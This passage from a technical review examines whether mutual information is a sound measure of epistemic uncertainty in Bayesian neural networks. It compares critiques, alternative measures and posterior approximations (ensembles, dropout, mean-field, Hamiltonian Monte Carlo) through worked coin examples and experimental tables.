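In one sense, the uniform belief does leave more to learn. Under the split belief, the first toss provides 1 bit of information about the bias and later tosses provide none. Under the uniform belief, the first toss provides 0.28 bits, the second 0.20 on average and the third 0.15. The total passes 1 bit at the seventh toss and then grows without limit, because an exact bias takes infinitely many digits to write down. This total matters to someone who wants to know the bias itself, but much less to someone who wants to predict the next toss, since the later digits hardly change the forecast.

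It is also doubtful that the uniform belief represents knowing nothing. A belief that is uniform over the bias is not uniform over the log-odds, the scale on which a classifier's last layer works, so which belief counts as ignorance depends on the choice of scale. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge a related view, held by some scholars, that no single probability distribution can distinguish having no information from knowing that all outcomes are equally likely. On that view, the problem begins with the posterior, before anyone chooses a measure.

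Whether an uncertainty score should stay the same when a belief shifts to different probabilities but keeps its width depends on how errors are penalized. Mutual information gives more weight to disagreement about improbable outcomes, so a belief spread evenly from 0 to 0.02 scores about 29 times as high as one spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51. This is sensible for someone who forecasts rare failures, because the first belief allows failures to be anything from impossible to one in fifty cases. For someone who measures loss by the squared error of a probability, the two beliefs are equally uncertain.

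In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) turn this dependence into a general method by deriving uncertainty measures from a loss function instead of choosing them by a list of properties. Logarithmic loss gives mutual information, and squared error gives the variance of the predicted probability. Variance stays the same when a belief moves without changing shape, so it meets one of the two requirements that mutual information fails. However, it still gives the split belief three times the value of the uniform one.

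The list of properties is in dispute. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) discusses a stricter proposal, under which epistemic uncertainty is zero only if the belief puts all its probability on a single bias. Mutual information satisfies this proposal, but the measures the paper recommends do not.

### Growing data and growing noise

Wimmer and colleagues also object to calculating aleatoric uncertainty by subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty. They argue that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum at the start of learning. If the two share a scale, the subtraction then gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even when the outcome depends on chance. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The argument assumes that a completely uninformed learner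 should have the maximum epistemic score, and anyone who accepts the high score of the split belief can reject that assumption.

They then looked for such problems in trained networks. In one experiment they trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images and expected the average entropy to rise towards a constant level as the networks learned. The table gives their results for the test images, scaled so that 1 is the highest possible entropy.

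| Share of training data | Total entropy | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.942 | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.775 | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 10% | 0.307 | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.071 |

The supposed measure of the images' ambiguity fell by 93%, although the images were as ambiguous at the end as at the start. The average entropy also fell on MNIST, from 0.034 to 0.004. The score started low on both datasets considering how poorly the networks performed with so few examples, and on CIFAR-10 it rose before it fell.

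An exact Bayesian would not expect such a decline in average entropy. The average entropy is the posterior mean of a fixed function of the parameters, so its expected value after new data equals its present value. For example, a uniform belief about a coin's bias has an average entropy of 0.72 bits. After two tosses, this falls to 0.66 if they match and rises to 0.84 if they differ. Matching tosses are twice as likely as differing ones under this belief, so the expected value is still 0.72. When the average entropy falls step after step, the labels are turning out to be more predictable than the model implied.

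The ensemble experiment supports the claim that the average entropy includes epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. However, an ensemble only approximates the posterior, and a Laplace approximation gave quite different scores on MNIST, so the result could be due to a fault in either the measure or the approximation.

The experiments with noise are harder to interpret. Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to grow with the noise, because noise makes the boundaries between classes harder to learn. In one experiment, they reduced the resolution of the MNIST digits before training. At 10% resolution (3 by 3 pixels), the ensemble's average entropy rose from 0.005 to 0.529, but its score rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. At 5% resolution, the average entropy rose to 0.762 and the score fell to 0.006. In another experiment, they shuffled up to 75% of the labels in an artificial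 dataset with four classes. The score of an ensemble of small networks stayed close to zero throughout, while that of a random forest rose slightly.

Theory gives little support to that expectation. The large-data formula of Jain and Bates can be written as

I ≈ (1/2n) tr(F(x) F⁻¹)

where F(x) is the Fisher information at input x, F is its average over the training inputs and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over inputs from the training distribution replaces F(x) with F, and the trace becomes d, the number of parameters. The average score is then d/(2n) nats, whatever the level of noise. Deep networks do not meet the conditions for this formula, but it shows that an exact score can stay flat while noise increases. Common sense points the same way for the digits. Sixty thousand examples are enough to learn nearly everything that nine pixels reveal about a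 digit, and the remaining uncertainty is then correctly aleatoric.

### Alternative measures

Schweighofer and colleagues agree with the critics that mutual information is flawed, but they locate the flaw elsewhere. In its KL form, the score compares each setting's prediction with the averaged prediction, as though the average were the truth. The true parameters are one particular setting, though, and it may be that no setting with any posterior probability predicts what the average predicts. Under the split belief, for example, the average is 50% heads, but neither hypothesis allows a fair coin. They propose comparing settings with each other:

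E[KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)] = E[KL(p_θ ‖ p̄)] + E[KL(p̄ ‖ p_θ′)]

where θ and θ′ are independent draws from the posterior. The first term on the right is the mutual information. The second, the reverse mutual information, measures how badly the averaged prediction would do if a single setting were true.

The next table compares this pairwise measure with mutual information and with the variance of the predicted probability.

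| Belief about the bias | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise KL (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.083 |
| Even split between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Even split between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.250 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.013 |

The pairwise measure gives different scores to the first two beliefs, which have the same mutual information. Schweighofer and colleagues count this as an advantage. They also welcome the infinite score for the split belief, since someone certain of green would be infinitely surprised by red. But that score makes the gap between the split belief and the uniform one infinite, which takes the measure further from what Wimmer and colleagues asked for. Moving a belief also still changes its score.

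When predictions are similar, the forward and reverse terms are nearly equal, so the pairwise measure is about twice the mutual information and ranks inputs in almost the same order. The bottom two rows show this. So the choice of measure matters mainly when networks disagree strongly or assign probabilities close to zero.

On ImageNet, the gain from using the pairwise measure instead of mutual information depended on how Schweighofer and colleagues obtained their sample of models. With Monte Carlo dropout, the pairwise measure raised the AUROC for unfamiliar images from 68.2% to 72.0%. With ten separately pretrained networks, it raised it only from 71.7% to 71.8%. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, the pairwise measure lowered the same ten networks' AUROC from 89.0% to 88.0%.

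*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) later placed both measures in a scheme of nine, defined by which model the user predicts with and what stands in for the unknown truth. The predictor and the stand-in can each be one fixed network, the averaged prediction or a fresh draw from the posterior. Mutual information applies when the user predicts with a fresh draw each time and treats the average as the truth. The pairwise measure uses a fresh draw for each. Only the measures that treat the average as the truth are certain to stay finite.

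Most people predict with the average of the networks rather than drawing a new random network each time. If that average also stands in for the truth, epistemic uncertainty is zero by definition, because the prediction and the assumed truth are the same. Alamri and colleagues reach a similar result from the loss function. For someone who will deploy one network out of an ensemble, mutual information measures the extra expected loss from disagreement between the networks. For someone who deploys the whole ensemble, it is part of the entropy of the combined prediction. Even with an exact posterior, whether mutual information counts as epistemic depends on which predictor the user plans to deploy.

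### The score as a forecast

Bickford Smith and colleagues set the list of properties aside and ask what quantity a user wants to know. If epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, the target is the difference between the entropy of the prediction now and its entropy after unlimited data. Suppose that unlimited data would single out the true parameters θ*. Then

long-run fall = H(p̄) − H(p_θ*)

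score = H(p̄) − E[H(p_θ)]

The two differ only in the last term. Because θ* is unknown, the score replaces the entropy under the true parameters with the posterior mean of the entropy, which is the estimate that minimises expected squared error under the posterior. This is equivalent to drawing parameters from the posterior, generating unlimited data from each draw, and averaging the entropies the model would reach. The average is accurate only if these simulated outcomes resemble the real one, and with few data the posterior still covers many parameters that are far from the truth.

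For a modeller with a uniform belief about a coin's probability of heads, the mutual information before the first toss is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, learning that probability leaves the entropy of the prediction at 1 bit, so the true reduction is zero. If the coin has two heads, the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. The mutual information equals the average reduction over all the coins the modeller considers possible, but no calculation from the posterior can show which coin is being tossed.

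### An experiment with exact inference

Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error in two models simple enough for exact posteriors. One modelled tosses of a fair coin, using a Beta prior. The other had to learn the mean and variance of a normal distribution, both of which were 1. The researchers drew datasets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, repeated everything with 50 random seeds, and compared the score with two targets: the long-run fall in the entropy of the prediction, and the average amount that one more real observation would teach about the parameters.

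The score was closer to the second target. Both errors shrank as the data grew and the predictions converged to the true distribution. Because inference was exact, the errors could come only from the model's unrealistic predictions of its future data.

A hand calculation with a uniform prior shows why looking one step ahead is easier. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first toss. The modeller now gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the mutual information score is 0.20 bits. One more toss of the real coin would provide 0.12 bits about the bias on average. The score is too high because the modeller overrates the chance of another head, which would provide more information than a tail. In the long run, the entropy of the prediction will rise from 0.92 bits to 1, so the true fall is −0.08 bits, which the score cannot match because mutual information is never negative.

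After five heads and five tails, the modeller gives heads the correct probability of one half, so the score of 0.058 bits is exactly the information the next toss will provide on average. But the prediction already has its final entropy of 1 bit. The long-run fall in entropy is therefore zero, and the score overestimates it by the full 0.058 bits. The score is right for the next toss if the forecast of that toss is correct, but to be right for the long run it also needs a posterior concentrated on parameters with the right amount of noise.

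A fair coin is an unfavourable case because its entropy is the highest possible, so the average entropy can only be lower. Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that their result holds everywhere, but they point out that earlier experiments with trained networks fit the pattern, including the one by Wimmer and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the data, the ensemble's score implied that total entropy would fall by 0.23, but with the full dataset it fell by 0.82. Assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have given a much closer estimate, 0.94.

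That comparison depends on the stage of training. With 10% of the data, the score was 0.15 and the total entropy was 0.31. The later fall was 0.19, so by then the score was the better estimate. Total entropy does well early on because the labels of such images are almost deterministic, so nearly all of the model's early uncertainty can disappear. It would do badly on data with a lot of real noise.

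### Why the score can still choose useful data

If the score helps in active learning because it estimates the long-run fall in entropy, then choosing data with a better estimate of that fall should produce more accurate models. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, total entropy tended to be the better estimate, but choosing data with the score still produced more accurate models.

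Their explanation is that active learning proceeds in small steps. The learner requests one label or a small batch, updates the model and chooses again. The useful quantity at each step is therefore how much the model would learn from the next label, and the score estimates this fairly well. Total entropy, by contrast, is high for an image that the model has learned is inherently ambiguous, even though the model would learn nothing from its label.

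Information about parameters is still not quite the right goal for someone who cares about predictions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference. If Z is a new observation and Y* is the label the user wants to predict, the expected drop in the score for Y* is

I(θ; Z) − I(θ; Z | Y*)

The first term is the information Z gives about the parameters, and the second is the information Z would still give about them if Y* were already known. An observation can give a lot of information about parameters that don't affect the prediction. If that is all it gives, the two terms are equal and the observation's value is zero.

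The evidence that mutual information beats total entropy is also mixed. Schweighofer and colleagues tested several measures in active learning with ensembles of five networks. On MNIST, they began with 20 labelled images and added five at a time. Mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures, ahead of pairwise KL divergence and reverse mutual information, but total entropy did equally well. Random choice beat all of them until the training set reached about 100 images.

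They also used Fashion-MNIST, starting with 1,000 labelled pictures of clothing and adding 15 at a time. Total entropy and average entropy both did better than every epistemic measure. Random choice did about as well as the epistemic measures up to about 1,500 images and slightly better after that. Scores from five networks are noisy, which may have hurt the epistemic measures more than total entropy. Whatever the cause, the advantage that Bickford Smith and colleagues set out to explain does not appear in every setting, so their account is best read as explaining why the score can work.

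### What a perfect posterior would leave open

Even with an exact posterior, the objection of Wimmer and colleagues would mean that reporting one number is not enough. A score of 0.28 bits may come from a belief spread over every bias or from two rival hypotheses, that the bias is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. The exact posterior distinguishes these cases, so anyone who had it could look at the spread of predictions directly or choose a measure suited to the decision at hand. The score would still be useful because, under the model's assumptions, it would correctly measure how much one more outcome is expected to teach.

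The argument of Bickford Smith and colleagues, by contrast, implies that further inspection of the posterior cannot correct the forecast. An exact posterior removes computational error, but the forecast is still based only on the prior and the observations so far. The model's owner could reasonably use the score to decide which label to buy next. Before concluding that a large collection of data would remove a given number of bits, though, the owner would do better to collect some and see how far the entropy falls.

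The exact score also doesn't show whether reducing the uncertainty requires more data or a different kind of data. Young constructs a case with two regions of inputs. All the training data come from the first region, where labels are fair coin tosses. In the second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, and data from the first region give no information about it. The exact score for an input in the second region is 1 bit, and it stays there no matter how many examples from the first region are added. One label from the second region reduces it to zero. If one example in 100,000 came from the second region, a dataset of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of containing any.

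The exact score also omits the error of the prediction itself. In their decomposition, Alamri and colleagues draw outcomes from the model's prediction and score them by logarithmic loss under the true probabilities. The expected loss has three parts: the mutual information, the average entropy and the KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth. For the fair coin that has landed heads once, these are 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08 bits. The modeller can compute the first two from the posterior. The third requires the true probabilities, which the modeller can learn about only by testing the predictions against real outcomes.

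## Whether more faithful posteriors give better scores

If mutual information scores are unreliable because the posterior is poorly approximated, more accurate approximations should give better scores. They might not if the problem is the prior or the measure itself. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the data fixed and changing only how they obtain the sample of networks.

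### Different methods on the same data

Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, using either a deep ensemble of ten networks or ten samples from a Laplace approximation. They then tested both on random polygons with three to five corners, which belong to neither class. Total entropy rose under both methods, but it was about five times as high with the Laplace approximation as with the ensemble. Almost all of the Laplace increase was in the mutual information score, while in the ensemble both the score and the average entropy rose.

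The methods also differed on rectangles that were nearly square. The ensemble's average entropy rose as the shapes approached a square, roughly as Wimmer and colleagues had expected for inputs near the class boundary. Under the Laplace approximation, most of the uncertainty was epistemic. The Laplace result is defensible because the training rectangles were all clearly tall or clearly wide, so they didn't determine exactly where the boundary lies. A rectangle slightly taller than it is wide still has a definite label, and more labelled examples like it would locate the boundary. If both methods approximate the posterior for the same model and prior, at least one must be far from the exact posterior, but the experiment can't show which.

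Changing the architecture also changes the scores. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, trained ensembles of three kinds of network on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. They tested the ensembles on clean images and on images with 9% of the pixels turned white. The last column of the table gives the average score divided by the average total entropy.

| Architecture | Accuracy, clean → noisy | Score, clean → noisy | Score as share of total entropy |
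|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.10 | 4% → 6% |
| Convolutional | 75% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.39 | 13% → 20% |
| Transformer | 65% → 20% | 0.08 → 0.27 | 9% → 24% |

The fully connected ensemble misclassified more than half of the clean images, yet 96% of its estimated uncertainty was aleatoric. The convolutional networks classified 75% of the same images correctly, so much of that uncertainty came from the limitations of the fully connected design rather than from chance. Linander and colleagues conclude that "the origin of uncertainty is not objective". A more accurate approximation would not remove this kind of difference, because each architecture is a different model with its own exact posterior.

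### Dropout and the amount of data

An exact posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, but the distribution that Monte Carlo dropout produces need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the examples and over the random choices of units to switch off, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying the whole training set doesn't change that average, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions stay the same.

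The proof assumes that the dropout rate and the penalty stay fixed. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) points out that, to keep the prior the same, the variational justification for dropout requires a weaker penalty as the dataset grows. The proof does not strictly apply if the penalty is weakened in this way. Osband and colleagues also concede that duplicated data are a somewhat contrived case.

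The underlying problem remains with fresh data and no penalty. Suppose a model estimates a quantity c from noisy measurements by adding up 100 equal weights, and dropout switches off each weight with probability one half. Minimising the squared error sets each weight to 2c/101, where c is the average measurement. The predictions' standard deviation is then about 10% of c, whether there are a hundred measurements or a million. An exact posterior would become about 100 times narrower as the measurements increased from a hundred to a million.

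*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) explains where this spread comes from. Dropout gives positive probability to only a finite set of parameter settings. Two units that can each be on or off give four settings, all made from the same trained weights. The probability of each setting depends on an arbitrary dropout rate. In Bayesian terms, the method draws the pattern of active units from a prior that it never updates on the data.

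Dropout scores can still fall as data accumulate, as they did in most of the steps Fellaji and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that better-trained classifiers give probabilities closer to 0 or 1, where the same spread in the log-odds changes the probabilities less. Osband and colleagues note that fitting the dropout rate to the data improves the approximation but gives no guarantee of how close the result is to exact inference.

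### Too little uncertainty between clusters

Approximate posteriors can also fail in the gap between two separate clusters of training data, where one would expect more uncertainty than inside either cluster. Foong and colleagues prove that some approximate posteriors cannot represent this extra uncertainty in a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise).

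For dropout, the theorem assumes that the inputs themselves are never dropped. The variance of the network's output is then a convex function of the input, so at any point on a line between two inputs it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends. The limit is looser for the mean-field approximation, which gives every parameter an independent normal distribution. There, the variance between two inputs cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends, and this holds only on certain lines, such as those through the origin, and only at points closer to the origin than both ends are. If the two ends have equal variances, this limit allows the standard deviation in the gap to be up to 1.41 times as large as at the clusters.

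The proof for dropout fits in a few lines. The output is Σ w_i r(a_i) + b, where r is the ReLU function, a_i is the input to hidden unit i, and w_i is that unit's output weight. Because dropout switches units off independently, the variance of the output is

Σ Var(w_i) r(a_i)² + Var(b)

Each a_i changes linearly with the network's input x, so each r(a_i)² is convex, and so is their sum. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and can make the variance peak in the middle.

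A network with three hidden units can compute v × [r(x + 1) − 2r(x) + r(x − 1)], whose graph is a tent that is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 and has height v at x = 0. If v is unknown and has a variance of 1, the output variance is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The variance is 0 at x = 1 only because the output weights v, −2v and v vary together. If they had the same variances but varied independently, the output variance would be 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. A network with independent output weights can have low variance at both ends only if the weights have almost no variance, and then its output variance is also low in the middle.

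These theorems concern the variance of the output, but they also limit mutual information. If the output is the log-odds of two classes, the score in nats cannot exceed one eighth of the output's variance. With dropout, if the variance is at most 0.1 at both clusters, the score cannot exceed 0.0125 nats anywhere on the line between them. The score can still be higher in the gap than at the clusters. If the two clusters belong to different classes, the prediction in the gap is closer to even odds, where the same spread in log-odds gives a higher score.

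To test whether the approximation was responsible, Foong and colleagues compared mean-field inference and dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the Gaussian process that the network becomes at infinite width. On a small regression problem, the two references gave almost the same results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters of data than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

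Two hidden layers remove the theoretical limit. Foong and colleagues prove that both approximate families can then match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired, again provided that dropout is not applied to the inputs. However, the trained networks' standard deviations in the gap were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Training removed the uncertainty in the gap even when they started from an approximate posterior with the right shape, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

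### A case where the better posterior clearly helped

The same paper tested active learning on a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 input variables. The experiment began with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always the one with the highest predictive variance. The infinitely wide network served as the model with exact inference. The table gives the test error, which would be about 1 for a model that always predicted the mean.

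| Posterior | One hidden layer: chosen by variance | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: chosen by variance | Four hidden layers: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, choosing points by uncertainty reduced the error to about a third of that of random choice. With a mean-field posterior and one hidden layer, it increased the error to six times that of random choice. The mean-field method picked no points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data, and too many from the outside.

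Although the criterion was variance, the result is relevant to mutual information. For a Gaussian process with constant noise variance σ², mutual information is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the variance of the predicted value. This increases with v, so both criteria choose the same points. But Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it with approximate posteriors, so the result shows how much damage a poor approximation can do but doesn't establish how often that happens.

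### Mutual information under a near-exact posterior

Gal and Smith compared the mutual information score itself under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and dropout. They began with a theorem about idealised networks that fit the training data perfectly and ignore any input change that preserves the label, such as a small shift of a digit. The theorem also assumes that the networks' mutual information exceeds a fixed threshold everywhere except near the training inputs and their label-preserving variations.

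A small perturbation cannot make such a network confidently wrong, and the network cannot be confident about a meaningless image. Near the training data, continuity keeps the prediction close to the correct label. Away from the data, the theorem assumes that uncertainty rises. Total entropy is always at least as large as mutual information, so a high score rules out a confident prediction. For example, if the score is above 0.47 bits in a two-class problem, neither class can have a probability above 90%. Gal and Smith acknowledge that some architectures do not behave this way, and that they have not proved that any such network exists.

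To see whether real networks come close, they needed images of known probability. They trained a generative model that turns points on a plane into digits, defined a density on the plane for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 training images from it. They then computed the score under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for images generated from a regular grid of points. Lower density correlated strongly with higher scores.

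Predictions from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior were also harder to attack. When Gal and Smith allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a standard attack changed an ordinary network's label for 52% of images, while random noise of the same size changed it for 3%. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the attack changed the label for 14% of images and the noise for 10%. With changes of up to 0.2, the ordinary network was wrong on 97% of the attacked images, and its predictions had an average entropy of only 0.03. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions were wrong on 32%, with an average entropy of 0.59.

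On real MNIST digits, the dropout score correlated with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo score but had holes, regions far from the data where the dropout score was near zero and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo score was not. Images from these holes looked like garbage, yet the dropout network classified them confidently. An ensemble of dropout networks with different random initializations removed many of the holes and had fewer than an ensemble of ordinary networks.

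This is good evidence that a better approximation can correct the ranking of inputs as well as the level of the scores. Its scope is narrow, though, because the test images all came from a two-dimensional slice of the space of possible images, and recognizing digits is an easy task.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a larger network

Izmailov and colleagues extended the comparison to a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, using as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The next table gives each method's accuracy and how often its most probable class matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The corrupted images are test images with added noise, blur and other damage. The agreement in the first row is between one run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the other two, so it is a rough ceiling for the other methods.

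| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On clean images, the ensemble came closer to the reference than mean-field inference, which many researchers regard as the only Bayesian method of the two. The ensemble's class probabilities still differed from the reference's by an average total variation distance of 0.115, compared with 0.074 between runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On corrupted images, the ensemble was six percentage points more accurate than the reference.

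Izmailov and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the unfamiliar inputs, AUROC was 85.7% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 85.3% for the ensemble. With house numbers, it was 88.1% and 85.3%. A specialised detector that needs no posterior reached 88.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.1% on house numbers. The more faithful posterior was slightly better than the ensemble, but for house numbers the choice of detection method mattered much more.

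These AUROC values are based on the probability of the most likely class, not mutual information, and averaged predictions can agree even when mutual information differs. Mutual information under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could be high, since for some test images successive samples alternated between giving the true class a probability near 1 and near 0.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior on the weights gives more probability to confident classifiers, and that the data do not offset this because very confident networks can fit the training labels. The average of many overconfident networks can still be well calibrated. If this explanation is right, the width of the prior affects how the total entropy divides between the mutual information and the average entropy of the individual networks, but tests of the averaged prediction show little of the change.

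Two 2025 studies, one by Rosso and colleagues and one by Jiménez and colleagues, also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but only on small models. Neither group tested whether its mutual information scores were more useful than an ensemble's. Jiménez and colleagues found very high variance, which also suggests that more faithful sampling does not necessarily bring the level of uncertainty closer to what retraining on fresh data would give.

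### Why accuracy fell on corrupted images

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's poor accuracy on corrupted images to weights that the training data do not constrain. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 44% accurate and a single ordinary network was 69% accurate, although Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more than five points better on clean images.

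For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black (zero) in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect a prediction during training. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, and each posterior sample has a random value for it. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, because only the penalty acts on them. When noise makes the corner pixels of a test image nonzero, the noise in those pixels has no effect on the ordinary network, but each posterior sample multiplies it by random weights.

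Izmailov and colleagues prove more generally that the same thing happens for any linear combination of inputs that is always zero in the training data. Such combinations are common in images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related. They propose a prior that gives little variance to weights in these directions, and it improved accuracy on corrupted images.

The variation across posterior samples that harms accuracy here may make mutual information more useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Suppose a digit gives the correct class, out of two, log-odds of 3, and a lit corner adds +6 or −6 with equal probability, depending on the posterior sample. With a dark corner, every sample gives the correct class a probability of 95%, so the mutual information is zero. With a lit corner, half the samples give it nearly 100% and half give it 5%. The average probability falls to 52%, but the mutual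 information rises to 0.86 bits. An ordinary ensemble whose networks all have zero weights on the corner would still classify the image correctly, but its mutual information would be zero, giving no sign that the image was unlike its training data.

The low accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on corrupted images is therefore not evidence that its mutual information scores are poor. In this example, a user would prefer the ensemble for getting the right label but the exact posterior for getting a warning. The proposed prior favours correct labels over warnings, because reducing the variance of unused weights also reduces the disagreement they cause.

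### The prior over functions

The corner pixels raise a warning only because the prior leaves their weights free. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that, in general, an exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs only if the prior makes the functions that fit the training data differ elsewhere.

Their simplest case has two hypotheses that give different predictions for every input. Once the data show which one is true, the posterior puts all its probability on it. Mutual information is then zero everywhere, including at inputs far from the training data. This happens even though the inference is correct and the model is well specified, because the prior allowed only two hypotheses and the data ruled one out.

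The prior that matters is the one over functions, which follows from the prior on the weights together with the architecture. Gaussian processes make it visible, because their kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the prior ties the function's value at x to its value at x′. After training on inputs X with noise variance σ², the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it. A common kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), is exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart, measured in units of the kernel's length scale. With one training point and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at that point, 0.64 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. Uncertainty returns to its prior level far from the data, as out-of-distribution detection requires.

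The kernels of common neural networks do not depend on distance alone. An extreme example is a ReLU network without bias terms, where multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten for every setting of the weights. Suppose two equally probable settings give an image log-odds of 1 and 2 in favour of "cat". The score is 0.018 nats. Making every pixel ten times as bright raises the log-odds to 10 and 20, so both settings give "cat" a probability close to 1 and the score falls below 0.0001 nats. The altered image is far outside the training data, but the exact posterior over these two settings would give a more confident prediction for it.

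D'Angelo and Henning tested practical architectures on data from two clusters, treating the task as regression so that inference in infinitely wide networks would be exact. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Finite-width networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved consistently with the infinite ones, so approximate inference could not explain the result. Networks with cosine units or radial basis functions (RBFs) do better because their kernels are similar to the RBF kernel.

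This is compatible with what Foong and colleagues found. The exact posterior of a ReLU network can be more uncertain between two clusters without being highly uncertain in every region that lacks data. It also explains why Gal and Smith had to assume, rather than derive, that uncertainty rises away from the training inputs.

A prior that helps detection can also harm prediction. Conversely, if a modeller builds a known 24-hour cycle into the prior, a week of data may be enough to forecast the next month. The posterior is then rightly confident about times far outside the training data, and mutual information no longer reveals that those times are new. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this trade-off might make Bayesian neural networks undesirable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

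Their argument also weakens a common test of approximate posteriors. Researchers often introduce a new method by showing that it detects unfamiliar inputs well, which implies that the exact posterior would too. If the exact posterior is a poor detector, an approximation can do better on this test by matching it less closely.

### Adding disagreement or searching for it

One way to control the prior over functions is to add it to the networks directly. Osband and colleagues give each member of an ensemble a second network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members' predictions agree where there are data, and elsewhere the fixed random networks can make them differ.

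For linear models with normal noise and a normal prior, this procedure gives exact samples from the posterior if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the targets. With a single unknown quantity, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the variance among the members is 1 with no data, 0.1 after nine measurements and 0.01 after ninety-nine. The random part loses influence as data accumulate, unlike the false labels in Fellaji and colleagues' conflictual loss. The samples are not guaranteed to be exact for deep networks, and Osband and colleagues judged the method by how well it helped software agents explore simulated environments, not by mutual information.

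In separate work from 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues search for disagreement one test input at a time. They start from a trained network and look for other parameter settings that keep the training loss low but whose predictions for that input differ as much as possible from the original network's. They do this because a small group of settings that disagree strongly can contribute much of the score, and ordinary sampling easily misses such a group. For example, if only 1% of networks disagree completely with the rest, a sample of five will usually include none of them.

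The search finds disagreeing networks far more often than sampling from the posterior would, which can inflate the score. In that example the true score is 0.056 nats. If the search finds one disagreeing network and the user averages it equally with the original, the estimate is 0.69 nats, twelve times too high. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which weights each network by its posterior probability relative to how likely the search is to produce it. If the disagreeing network gets a weight of 1%, the estimate is correct.

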